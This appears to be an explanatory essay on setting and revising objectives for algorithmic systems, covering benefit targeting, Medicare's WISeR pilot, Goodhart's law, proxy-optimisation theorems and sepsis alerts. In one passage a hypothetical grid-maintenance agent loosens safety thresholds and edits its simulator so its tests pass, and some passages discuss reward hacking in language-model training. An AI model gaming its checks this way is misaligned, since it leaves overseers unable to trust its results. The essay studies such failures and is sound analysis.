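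Whoever designs the form can determine what staff may do with a flag. If the form has one box for "overpayment" and another for "no overpayment", an investigator who discovers that the care worker has been getting too little has nowhere to record it, and may have no power to pay her the difference. Legislatures sometimes set the options themselves. Raji and colleagues mention an American state law under which judges must follow a risk score's recommendation or file a reason for departing from it, which makes disagreeing more work than complying.

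### The chain from score to outcome

Raji and colleagues put these choices into one notation. A person's data are $X$. The model turns them into a risk score, $R(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the expected value of an outcome $Y$ among people with the same data. The score leads to an assessment, $\hat{Y}$, a category such as "high risk". In the simplest case, a cut-off $t$ determines the assessment: $\hat{Y} = 1$ if $R(X) > t$, and 0 otherwise. Someone then makes a decision, $D$, which affects the outcome.

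$$X \rightarrow R \rightarrow \hat{Y} \rightarrow D \rightarrow Y \qquad \text{(all under a policy } Z\text{)}$$

The organisation itself sets the policy $Z$, which covers whether to use the system at all, for which cases, whether staff see the score, how many risk levels there are and which actions staff can take. An investigator at the benefits agency works at $D$, one claim at a time. Only someone with authority over $Z$ can change the form, the target variable or $t$.

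An accuracy test compares $R$ with $Y$ and leaves out $D$, so it doesn't show whether an organisation can do anything useful with the prediction. Liu and colleagues cite two attempts to keep students from dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools suggested weak effects or none. The programmes and studies differ too much to show why the results differed. But even knowing exactly which pupils are likely to leave is of little use to a school that has no help to offer them.

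Prediction alone is enough when everyone knows what the action does. Raji and colleagues give the example of an umbrella, which certainly keeps you dry, so you only need to know whether it will rain. Housing support, job training and extra nursing are less dependable, and help some people much more than others.

### Choosing by risk or by benefit

Suppose a town can offer housing support to only some of the people who need it. Write $Y(0)$ for what happens to a person without the support and $Y(1)$ for what happens with it. Raji and colleagues compare two rules for choosing whom to help:

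$$\pi_{\text{risk}}(X) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] > t\,\big]$$

$$\pi_{\text{benefit}}(X) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X] > t\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1, meaning "help this person", when the condition in brackets holds. The risk rule picks people who will do worst without support, while the benefit rule picks those for whom support makes the most difference. As written, the benefit rule applies when $Y$ is something good, such as having a home. When $Y$ is something bad, the benefit is the fall in risk, $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$.

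Here are three invented people and their chances of being homeless within two years.

| | Without support | With support | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, years on the street, with an addiction | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Ben, evicted after losing a job | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Carla, staying with friends | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

If the town has one place, it goes to Ana under the risk rule and to Ben under the benefit rule. The expected number of people who end up homeless is 1.7 under the risk rule (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) and 1.4 under the benefit rule (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3). With two places, Ana and Ben get them under the risk rule, for an expected total of 1.30, and Ben and Carla get them under the benefit rule, for a total of 1.25. To lower the total by 0.05, the town would pass over Ana, who is almost certain to become homeless without help, and help Carla, who probably wouldn't.

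Even if every number in the table were exact, people would still disagree about which rule is right. Suppose homelessness would be $w$ times as bad for Ana as for the others, perhaps because she is more likely to die of it. Helping her then averts $0.10w$ of harm. If there is a single place, she should get it ahead of Ben if $0.10w$ exceeds 0.40, which means $w$ is above 4. If there are two places, she should get the second ahead of Carla if $w$ is above 1.5. Doctors can help estimate Ana's chance of dying, but how much extra weight the worst-off deserve is a moral question, which in a town the council should answer.

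Raji and colleagues accept that a service can reasonably give priority either to the most vulnerable people or to those who would benefit most. The first rule reflects a value many societies hold, and the second achieves the greatest average improvement with limited places. They object to choosing between the rules by accident. A service that ranks people by the VI-SPDAT, which estimates the risk of returning to homelessness without more support, has adopted the first rule, even if no one there knew there was an alternative.

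The risk rule is also easier to apply. Nobody sees the same person both with and without support, so estimating benefit requires comparisons between similar people, which are harder to get right than a forecast. Staff may also ignore recommendations based on estimated benefit. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which some caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended the job programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but those caseworkers largely ignored it.

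A council that saw the table might reject both rules and ask why the support does so little for Ana. If more intensive support cut her risk from 90% to 40%, she would rank first under either rule. Raji and colleagues see a large gap between the two rankings as a warning that the available help may not work for the worst-off. They also cite research in which expanding access improved people's welfare more than better predictions did. A data scientist whose job is to rank the applicants can neither change the support nor expand access to it.

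### When cost stood in for illness

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example of a badly chosen target. American hospitals used commercial software to pick out patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The purpose was to help people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Cost was a natural proxy, since sick people generally cost more and insurers record every bill. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as sick.

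The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an analyst who checked the software against its own target would have found little wrong. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The share rose to 46.5% in this simulation, though people often quote that figure as the result of fixing the software. The researchers also trained their own models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the target was total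 cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. When it tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score fell by 84%. The new target still ranked patients by need, without measuring whether the programme would help the neediest patients most.

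### Paying vendors a share of the savings

An organisation can also set an objective through a contract, because a vendor has good reason to deliver what it is paid for. Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65, relies heavily on this incentive in WISeR, a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. For certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, doctors must either ask a private company for approval beforehand or let the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies use AI, and a clinician must review every refusal.

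The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, or CMS, runs Medicare and designed the trial. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives two aims: less spending on care that is fraudulent, wasteful or of little value, and care at least as good as before. The payment depends mainly on the first. CMS pays each company a share of the spending it averts, which CMS calculates for each refusal that stands:

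$$\text{payment} = \text{benchmark} \times (1 - \text{discount}) \times \text{payment rate} \times \text{quality adjustment}$$

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that region has the treatment. The discount removes savings that Medicare's regular contractors would have made anyway. If they used to refuse 3% of such claims, CMS takes 3% off. For a treatment with a benchmark of $5,000 and a hypothetical payment rate of 10%, a company with a perfect quality score earns $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 = $485 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

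CMS built in protections. It doesn't pay for a refusal that the company later reverses, takes the money back if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and wins an appeal, and pays only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days. It also audits decisions, surveys doctors and patients, and lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores. Low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to records that became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them.

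The maximum cut reduces the $485 to $436.50. A company with the lowest quality score could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more requests, as long as those extra refusals weren't overturned. CMS can also withhold pay or end the contract, which may worry companies more, and no evidence shows that any company made this calculation. But under the formula, a company earns the same for refusing an injection the patient didn't need as for refusing one she needed but gave up trying to get.

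The case for the trial starts from doctors' opposite incentive. Medicare pays them for each treatment, so they earn more by providing more. CMS credits an earlier approval scheme with part of the fall in Medicare spending on certain outpatient procedures, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance trips found no harm to patients. Those results support requiring approval in advance, but they offer little evidence about paying reviewers for each refusal, because Medicare's regular contractors are paid for the cost of reviewing, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains.

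Early results are poor on speed and otherwise hard to interpret. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If both percentages cover the same requests, the physicians reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Case review evidently helped there, but the reversals also suggest that the first stage refused far too many requests.

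Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and patterns of refusals. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

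As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. A high refusal rate could mean that doctors were ordering many useless procedures or that companies were turning down useful ones. CMS has hired the research firm Mathematica to find out whether the trial cuts spending without reducing quality, according to a contract record on HigherGov. Until that work is done, the number of refusals is a better measure of the companies' earnings than of waste.

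CMS also had other ways to pursue the purpose. On the day WISeR began, the agency imposed a flat price on skin substitutes, an expensive wound treatment that is also on the WISeR list in some regions. The flat price doesn't require anyone to judge individual patients' cases, and Think Global Health reports that it should save Medicare nearly $20 billion a year.

Few people outside CMS had a chance to discuss any of this beforehand. In an update dated 23 December 2025, nine days before the trial officially started, the version history of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) records a change to the payment method, made by contract amendment. In May 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that the government should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The Senate voted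 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, Hanson reports, and the temporary law now funding the trial expires on 11 December.

### Justify first, then ask the public

Green, whose criticism of case review appeared earlier, proposes a way to make such choices public. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and get the justification approved by a democratically accountable body or the public.

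The agency must first justify using an algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency must ask how much the decision depends on human discretion and how far it can trust the algorithm. If discretion matters little and the algorithm is reliable, software can largely make the decision. Otherwise people should decide alone, except in mixed cases, where only one of those conditions holds and research shows that adding the algorithm improves people's decisions.

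If the agency wants people and software to work together, Green asks it to test the combination. Developers would first run cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff behave afterwards, since the way they use a score can change over time. When Green was writing, some laws already required impact assessments, but none required this kind of test.

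Green borrows existing procedures for the public stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval. US federal agencies that make regulations must publish a proposal, take comments and justify the final rule in light of them. Green would extend this to algorithms.

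Green also wants the public involved earlier, when an agency is still deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring. Claimants could contribute most at that stage. The care worker knows that her employer's payroll program files two months' wages as one, and could have said so before the agency began treating irregular wages as suspicious. At a public hearing on a finished model, she can mainly say yes or no to it.

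All this takes time, and delay harms people if the system would have helped them. Keeler (2026), in *None the WISeR*, counts GAO's procedural decision among the things that derail reform of medical approvals. But WISeR is a weak argument for moving fast. CMS launched it six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF's records show that Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Because a system that approves every request prevents no waste, Ohio would have lost very little by starting later.

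Cost is a more serious objection. A national agency can afford two rounds of experiments, but a town that buys its software because it can't build any probably can't. Towns could share their evidence, but Liu and colleagues warn that the same kind of tool performs very differently from place to place. Green's restriction to high-stakes uses partly answers the objection. If a town still can't afford to test a system for high-stakes decisions, it probably shouldn't buy it.

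Another risk is that the groups with the most money at stake take over the process. A hearing on WISeR would involve vendors who earn money from refusals and doctors, many of whom earn money from the procedures refused. Patients waiting for a back operation would be the least likely to attend. Council members would also depend on the agency's report on its own proposal, and their approval could make a bad system look legitimate, a problem Green also sees in human review. It would help to pay for claimants to have expert representation and to make every approval expire unless the agency returns with results.

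### Writing an objective that can fail

Any kind of approval achieves little if the objective is so vague that almost any result would meet it, as with "Use AI to strengthen the integrity of payments." The benefits agency could instead write something like this, again with invented figures.

| The document states | For the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| The purpose and where it comes from | To pay people what the benefits law entitles them to, no more and no less |
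| The target variable, and what it leaves out | Errors above €100 in either direction; leaves out hardship, and errors in claims nobody opens |
| The threshold and the reason for it | A 73% chance of error, counting €300 of harm to each honest person investigated |
| Limits on errors | No group's honest claimants wrongly flagged at more than 1.25 times another's rate; no third investigation of someone cleared twice |
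| Permitted actions | Ask for payslips, contact the employer, reclaim money, pay arrears; no stopping of payments before a ruling |
| How the vendor earns money | A fixed fee, with no share of recoveries |
| The comparison | The agency's previous written rules, with the same number of investigators |
| What counts as failure, and when | Fewer errors corrected than under the previous rules by 31 December 2027, or a breach of any limit for two quarters running |
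| Who answers for it | The agency head signs; a named committee can change the objective or stop the system |

Without the model, the agency would still pick claims to investigate, using some older rule. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. To judge whether recovering €4.32 million is a success, the agency has to compare it with what 10,000 investigations chosen by the old rule would have recovered, and that comparison is easy to leave out.

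The threshold for failure has to be set before the results come in. Otherwise managers can wait to see which figures improved and report those. Six months into the WISeR pilot, 31 members of the House of Representatives were still asking CMS which benchmarks it used to judge the vendors, according to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's). In the letter, from Representative DelBene's office (2026), they also asked how many requests the vendors had approved, refused and dismissed in each state.

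## Why a fixed objective comes apart from its purpose

The benefits agency's written objective openly leaves out both hardship and errors in claims that nobody opens. These gaps may do little harm in the first year, but they tend to do more as the agency gets better at meeting the objective, even if neither the document nor the purpose changes.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in monetary policy. He observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that wants good research and starts maximising its publication count. At first the research improves, but then the staff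 begin to publish variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

The adage doesn't specify when this happens or how bad it gets, and past data don't settle either question. Departments that published more may well have done better research when nobody was counting publications, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, such a correlation doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, so the proxy has to be tested under the pressure it will face.

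### An objective that mentions too little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$, because the others are too hard to measure or list. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine changes the world bit by bit to raise the objective, and it can take any route that eventually gets the objective as high as possible.

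Theorem 1 is that if this process settles down, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the objective and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then rise, so the process could not have settled down.

The proof holds for a machine with perfect data and no bugs. It doesn't show that the outcome is bad, since the neglected attributes might matter very little.

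### A recommender that gets better, then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about ad revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). They put the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Users have only so much attention, which the model represents with a budget on the squares:

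$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

In a simplified version, no attribute can go below zero and the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget. Suppose it raises revenue and engagement by one point each per month, and lowers diversity and well-being equally to stay within the budget.

| Month | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective ($A+B$) | True value ($U$) |
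|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Just after 6 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because of the squares, the same gain in revenue reduces diversity by more and more over time. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by a seventh as much. By month 4 the loss equals the gain, and by month 6 it is seven times the gain. The recommender keeps trading diversity for revenue because its objective gives diversity no weight.

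A manager whose dashboard shows revenue and engagement sees both improve throughout, with no sign of the turn in true value at month 4. Only a measure from outside the objective, such as a user survey, can reveal that turn, and its timing matters. Someone who measured true value only at launch and at month 6 would get 16 both times and might conclude that the recommender had made no difference.

### How far value can fall

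The floor at zero limits the damage in this example to 1.9 points below the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers cases without that protection, and it needs two conditions. First, for any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. This happens, for instance, when each attribute adds less and less value for each extra unit of resources spent on it. Second, some attribute that the objective leaves out must have a sufficiently low floor. For any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising an incomplete objective eventually takes the world below that level.

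Neth illustrates the danger with an example in which people care about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, and true value is their sum. The budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the objective counts only happiness. Optimisation starts from (3, 3), where the true value is 6. If beauty cannot fall below 0, optimisation ends at about (4.25, 0), where the true value is about 4.25. If beauty can fall as far as −100, happiness rises by only another 0.07, to about 4.32, while true value drops to about −96.

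Neth makes two objections to Theorem 2, and both seem right. First, the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy will do harm, because the floor may prevent it. From a start of (2, 2), the same process with a floor at zero raises value slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in those cases too.

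Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some attribute outside the objective is above its floor today and any achievable world in which it hit the floor would be worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the objective for long enough leaves people worse off than doing nothing. An agency could ask its board whether any amount of recovered money could make up for investigations so frightening that nobody entitled to a benefit dared to claim it. If the answer is no, nobody should maximise recoveries indefinitely. A board would also want to know when the harm would arrive, but neither Neth's condition nor the theorems give a date.

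### Would a fuller objective help?

Adding what is missing from an objective does not always fix it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective can include everything people care about and still lead to bad outcomes if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. In the paper's example, software that runs a restaurant counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve the most meals.

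The recommender has the same weakness. Suppose its objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement seven times the weight of the other two. The best state on that objective is (7, 7, 1, 1), where true value is 16, the same as at launch. Including every attribute does prevent pure waste, because the machine will never lower one without raising another. Cross and colleagues also prove only that harmful weights exist, and don't estimate how likely anyone is to choose them.

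A more ambitious argument concerns how much a designer would have to specify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that grade outcomes, whatever actions led to them. They find a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that such an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

$$\text{information needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \times d$$

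$d$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, and $p$ is the highest chance that any given outcome turns out to be achievable. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs roughly a million acceptable outcomes. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is graded on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer who noticed either trick could forbid it, but there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

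The proof makes the harsh assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them. Real designers can generalise better than that, and a benefits model that can only rank claims has no simulator to edit. The same paper also contains an encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective containing very little information can improve on the status quo if the agent optimises it only gently. Marklund and colleagues suspect that continually updating the objective would do better still, but leave open when that would be enough to avert catastrophe.

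### Two remedies and what they assume

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the machine from affecting any attributes the objective leaves out. If those attributes stay constant and the objective values the others correctly, every gain in the objective is a real gain.

In the recommender example, this remedy is safe but useless, because true value stays at 16. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 points in the budget, and the other two are already split between revenue and engagement in the best way. A minimum works better than a freeze. If neither diversity nor well-being may fall below 4, the recommender stops with both at 4 and with revenue and engagement at about 5.8 each, for a true value of 19.7. Any minimum between 1 and 7 gives a true value above 16, so the designers needn't get it exactly right. The benefits agency's limit on wrongly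 flagging one group more than another is a minimum of this sort.

The other remedy is to revise the objective at intervals. It can't work against a machine that would destroy any amount of diversity for a speck of revenue, and in that worst case the best plan is to switch the machine off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from other attributes only what it needs for the objective. They then define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a little more of it, divided by what it costs:

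$$\text{sensitivity of } s_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

(Here $C$ is the resource constraint, not content diversity.) If the objective consists of the $J$ most sensitive attributes, raising it also raises true value, as long as the world stays close to its state when people chose those attributes. When the world has moved too far from that state, people choose the attributes again.

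For the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At launch, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right objective. By month 5, the objective has raised revenue and engagement so much that their sensitivity is only 0.08, compared with 0.13 for diversity and well-being, and the objective should change.

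Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure the very things that were too hard to measure, and asks why anyone who could do that would need a proxy. Organisations have a fairly good answer. A recommender needs a number for every post, millions of times a day, and nobody can survey the community about each one, but the company can survey a few thousand users every month. Neth also suggests the less demanding plan of optimising, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping if they get worse. People can do this without knowing the sensitivities. The plan can still go wrong if harm takes years to appear, or if value is falling because of a recession unrelated to the software.

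### When to review, and with what

The guarantee for revising objectives comes with a speed limit. Suppose the objective is reliable while the world stays within a distance $r$ of its starting point, and the machine moves the world by at most $\varepsilon$ per month. The time between reviews, $\delta$, must then satisfy

$$\delta \le \frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

If the machine works twice as fast, people must review it twice as often. With the recommender, a yearly review comes months after diversity has reached zero. Quarterly reviewers see true value rise to 19.7, then find it back at 16 at the next review. Monthly reviewers notice the fall at month 5, when true value has dropped by half a point. But if engineers double the recommender's pace, monthly reviewers see true value at 18.8, then 20, then 16, so monthly reviews are also too slow.

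Reviews of an objective should be timed by how much training or work the system has done since the last correction, rather than by the calendar. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes simulations in which new systems performed almost perfectly when trained on an objective that human feedback had corrected. In the simulation of blood-glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the correction had covered. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes timing reviews of AI assistants by how quickly performance decays after each intervention. If half the effect is gone after twenty tasks, the next review should come after roughly twenty tasks.

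For the benefits agency, this means a review after each retraining, threshold change or new vendor contract, and by a fixed date even if none of these occurs. New contracts are included because payment terms also set an objective, as they did for WISeR's vendors.

AI training lets us watch the whole cycle at high speed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write short stories, using grades from another copy of the same model as the objective. A much stronger model played the expert, whose judgement was the real goal and whose time was assumed to be scarce. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Because the decline was hard to reverse, Ye and Benton had the expert score about 100 stories every 50 steps. When the scores dropped significantly,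 they stopped training and used the expert's comments to rewrite the grader's instructions.

Training on the expert's own scores gave the largest possible improvement. The original grader achieved 8% of that improvement. Rewriting the grader's instructions raised this to as much as 35%, using about a fiftieth as many expert judgements, but most of the gain came from the first rewrite and later ones added little. Retraining the grader on the expert's comments at fixed intervals worked much better, achieving about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the judgements. The comments mattered, because a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 steps of every update.

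Ye and Benton used an AI expert, which is easier to consult than a human one, and ran each method only once or twice. Their results still suggest that reviewers help more by recording why a decision was bad than by only scoring it. On a second task, writing research plans, retraining again worked well but rewriting the instructions did no better than leaving them unchanged, so rewording an objective may achieve little.

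*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true scores over a moving window. The correlation should be near 1, and a drift towards zero or below suggests that the proxy no longer tracks the true score. However, Ye and Benton sometimes saw the expert's scores fall while the correlation was still positive, and they needed on the order of a thousand samples to measure it cleanly. An agency that can run only one check should track the outside measure itself.

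### Weak optimisers and disputed purposes

Few organisations push an objective to its limit. The benefits agency might retrain its model once a year, and its staff can open only 10,000 files however good the model gets. For a decade, it may optimise no further than the first three rows of the recommender's table, where the proxy works well. Stopping the recommender at month 3 captures 19.7 of a possible 20 points. Many errors in an objective are also harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a language model's training wrongly scores an output, but the score is below the model's starting average, the model will generally not drift towards that output, so the error usually does no harm. The exception is when the underrated output is one of the best available. The benefits agency's first objective underrated flags on underpaid claimants in this way.

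A harder problem is that the model assumes a single human with a single idea of value. Suppose an advocate for users gives diversity and well-being twice the weight of revenue and engagement, and an investor does the opposite. By the advocate's weights, the recommender starts doing harm just after month 2, while by the investor's it keeps improving until month 5. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree for three months about whether to stop. As with the town's housing places, someone with the authority to choose the weights has to do so, because better measurement won't settle the disagreement.

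### What revision costs

Reviews can catch problems early, but holding them constantly would take a lot of experts' time. When Ye and Benton revised the grader's instructions, they used most of their expert judgements to look for problems and choose between versions.

More frequent reviews also mean less data for each one. In one week, the benefits agency handles about 770 honest claimants from group B and 2,900 from group A. With numbers that small, a standard test would miss a gap between wrongful-flag rates of 2% and 3% about two times in three. If there were no gap, 52 weekly tests at the usual 5% level would still produce two or three false alarms a year. An agency that changed its objective after each alarm would mostly be reacting to random variation.

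People can also game the reviews. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a backer who must decide whether to keep supporting a project, while the person running it can pay to inflate its results. Too much transparency can leave the backer knowing less, because it encourages more inflation, and some noise in the monitoring may help. The model is simplified, but it suggests announcing when a review will happen and not which cases or measures the reviewers will examine. It is also a reason not to tie managers' bonuses to the outside measure, since the user survey would then become a target too. Similarly, if the company adds diversity to the recommender's objective, reviewers need a different independent check.

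The people running the pipeline may even game revisions to the objective. An agency about to miss its target can announce that the target was out of date, and sometimes that will be true. It can guard against this by revising the objective separately from the test for failure. If the benefits agency changes its target variable in 2027, it should report both the old and new measures for a while, and it should still have to show by 31 December that it corrected more errors than its previous rules would have.

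## Measuring what the whole system does

The benefits agency can't show that it is doing better than it did under its previous rules just by reporting its model's accuracy. It needs to know whether the model predicts well, whether staff decide differently because of it, and whether people end up better off as a result, since a system can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

Developers mostly measure how well a system predicts, because they can do that with old data and without anyone else's cooperation. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Only three of the studies looked at what happened to patients.

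### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its reported AUC was above 0.80. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 a University of Michigan team tested the model on patients at their own hospital. It missed 67% of those with sepsis, as Raji and colleagues recount, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

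Some of that gap exists because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which one of the researchers, quoted in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, called imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The AUC also averages performance over every possible alert threshold, while a hospital has to pick one.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. It predicted better than the old version, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, but it is still hard to use. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at one health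 system and 37 at another. The AUC also depends on the counting method. At Michigan it was 0.82 when each visit counted once and 0.72 when every score during the stay counted separately.

Wong and colleagues did not set out to study whether fewer patients died. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two randomised trials of other alerts, which offer some evidence. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a flag in their record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The flag and message cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, the median patient with the flag and message spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, a model with an AUC of 0.93 cut the median wait only from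 50 minutes to 46.

The Thai model was very accurate, but the hospital was already treating most patients within the hour, so even a perfect alert could not have saved much time. A hospital deciding whether to buy an alert should probably check how late it gives antibiotics before it considers the alert's AUC.

### School warnings and small effects

The evidence on dropout prediction is just as mixed, with a clear rise in graduation at Georgia State University and little or no effect in Wisconsin's schools. The Georgia State trial tested a whole programme of data-guided advising, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed beyond the advisers' time.

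Raji and colleagues want evaluators to measure separately how a score changes decisions and how those decisions change outcomes. If a warning never causes staff to withdraw help, then:

$$\text{effect of the warnings} = \text{extra share of pupils helped} \times \text{effect of the help on those pupils}$$

Suppose warnings lead counsellors to help an extra 10% of the flagged pupils, and this help raises a pupil's chance of graduating from 70% to 80%. The graduation rate among flagged pupils then rises from 70% to 71%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, a trial of the warnings would need about 32,600 pupils in each group to detect this rise, whereas a trial of the help itself would need only about 290 in each group.

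Many disappointing results for warning systems may therefore be due to studies that were too small or counsellors who had no time. A school can easily check whether more pupils got help after the warnings began. If no more did, it should look at counsellors' workloads and at how the warnings reach them. If more pupils got help but graduation rates haven't improved after a few years, the help probably isn't working, and a more accurate model would only direct more pupils to it.

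### Bail scores in Utah

Courts have gone further than schools in using experiments to test scores. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses defendants' age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial, and dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in four Utah counties that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA for each defendant. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests.

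| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
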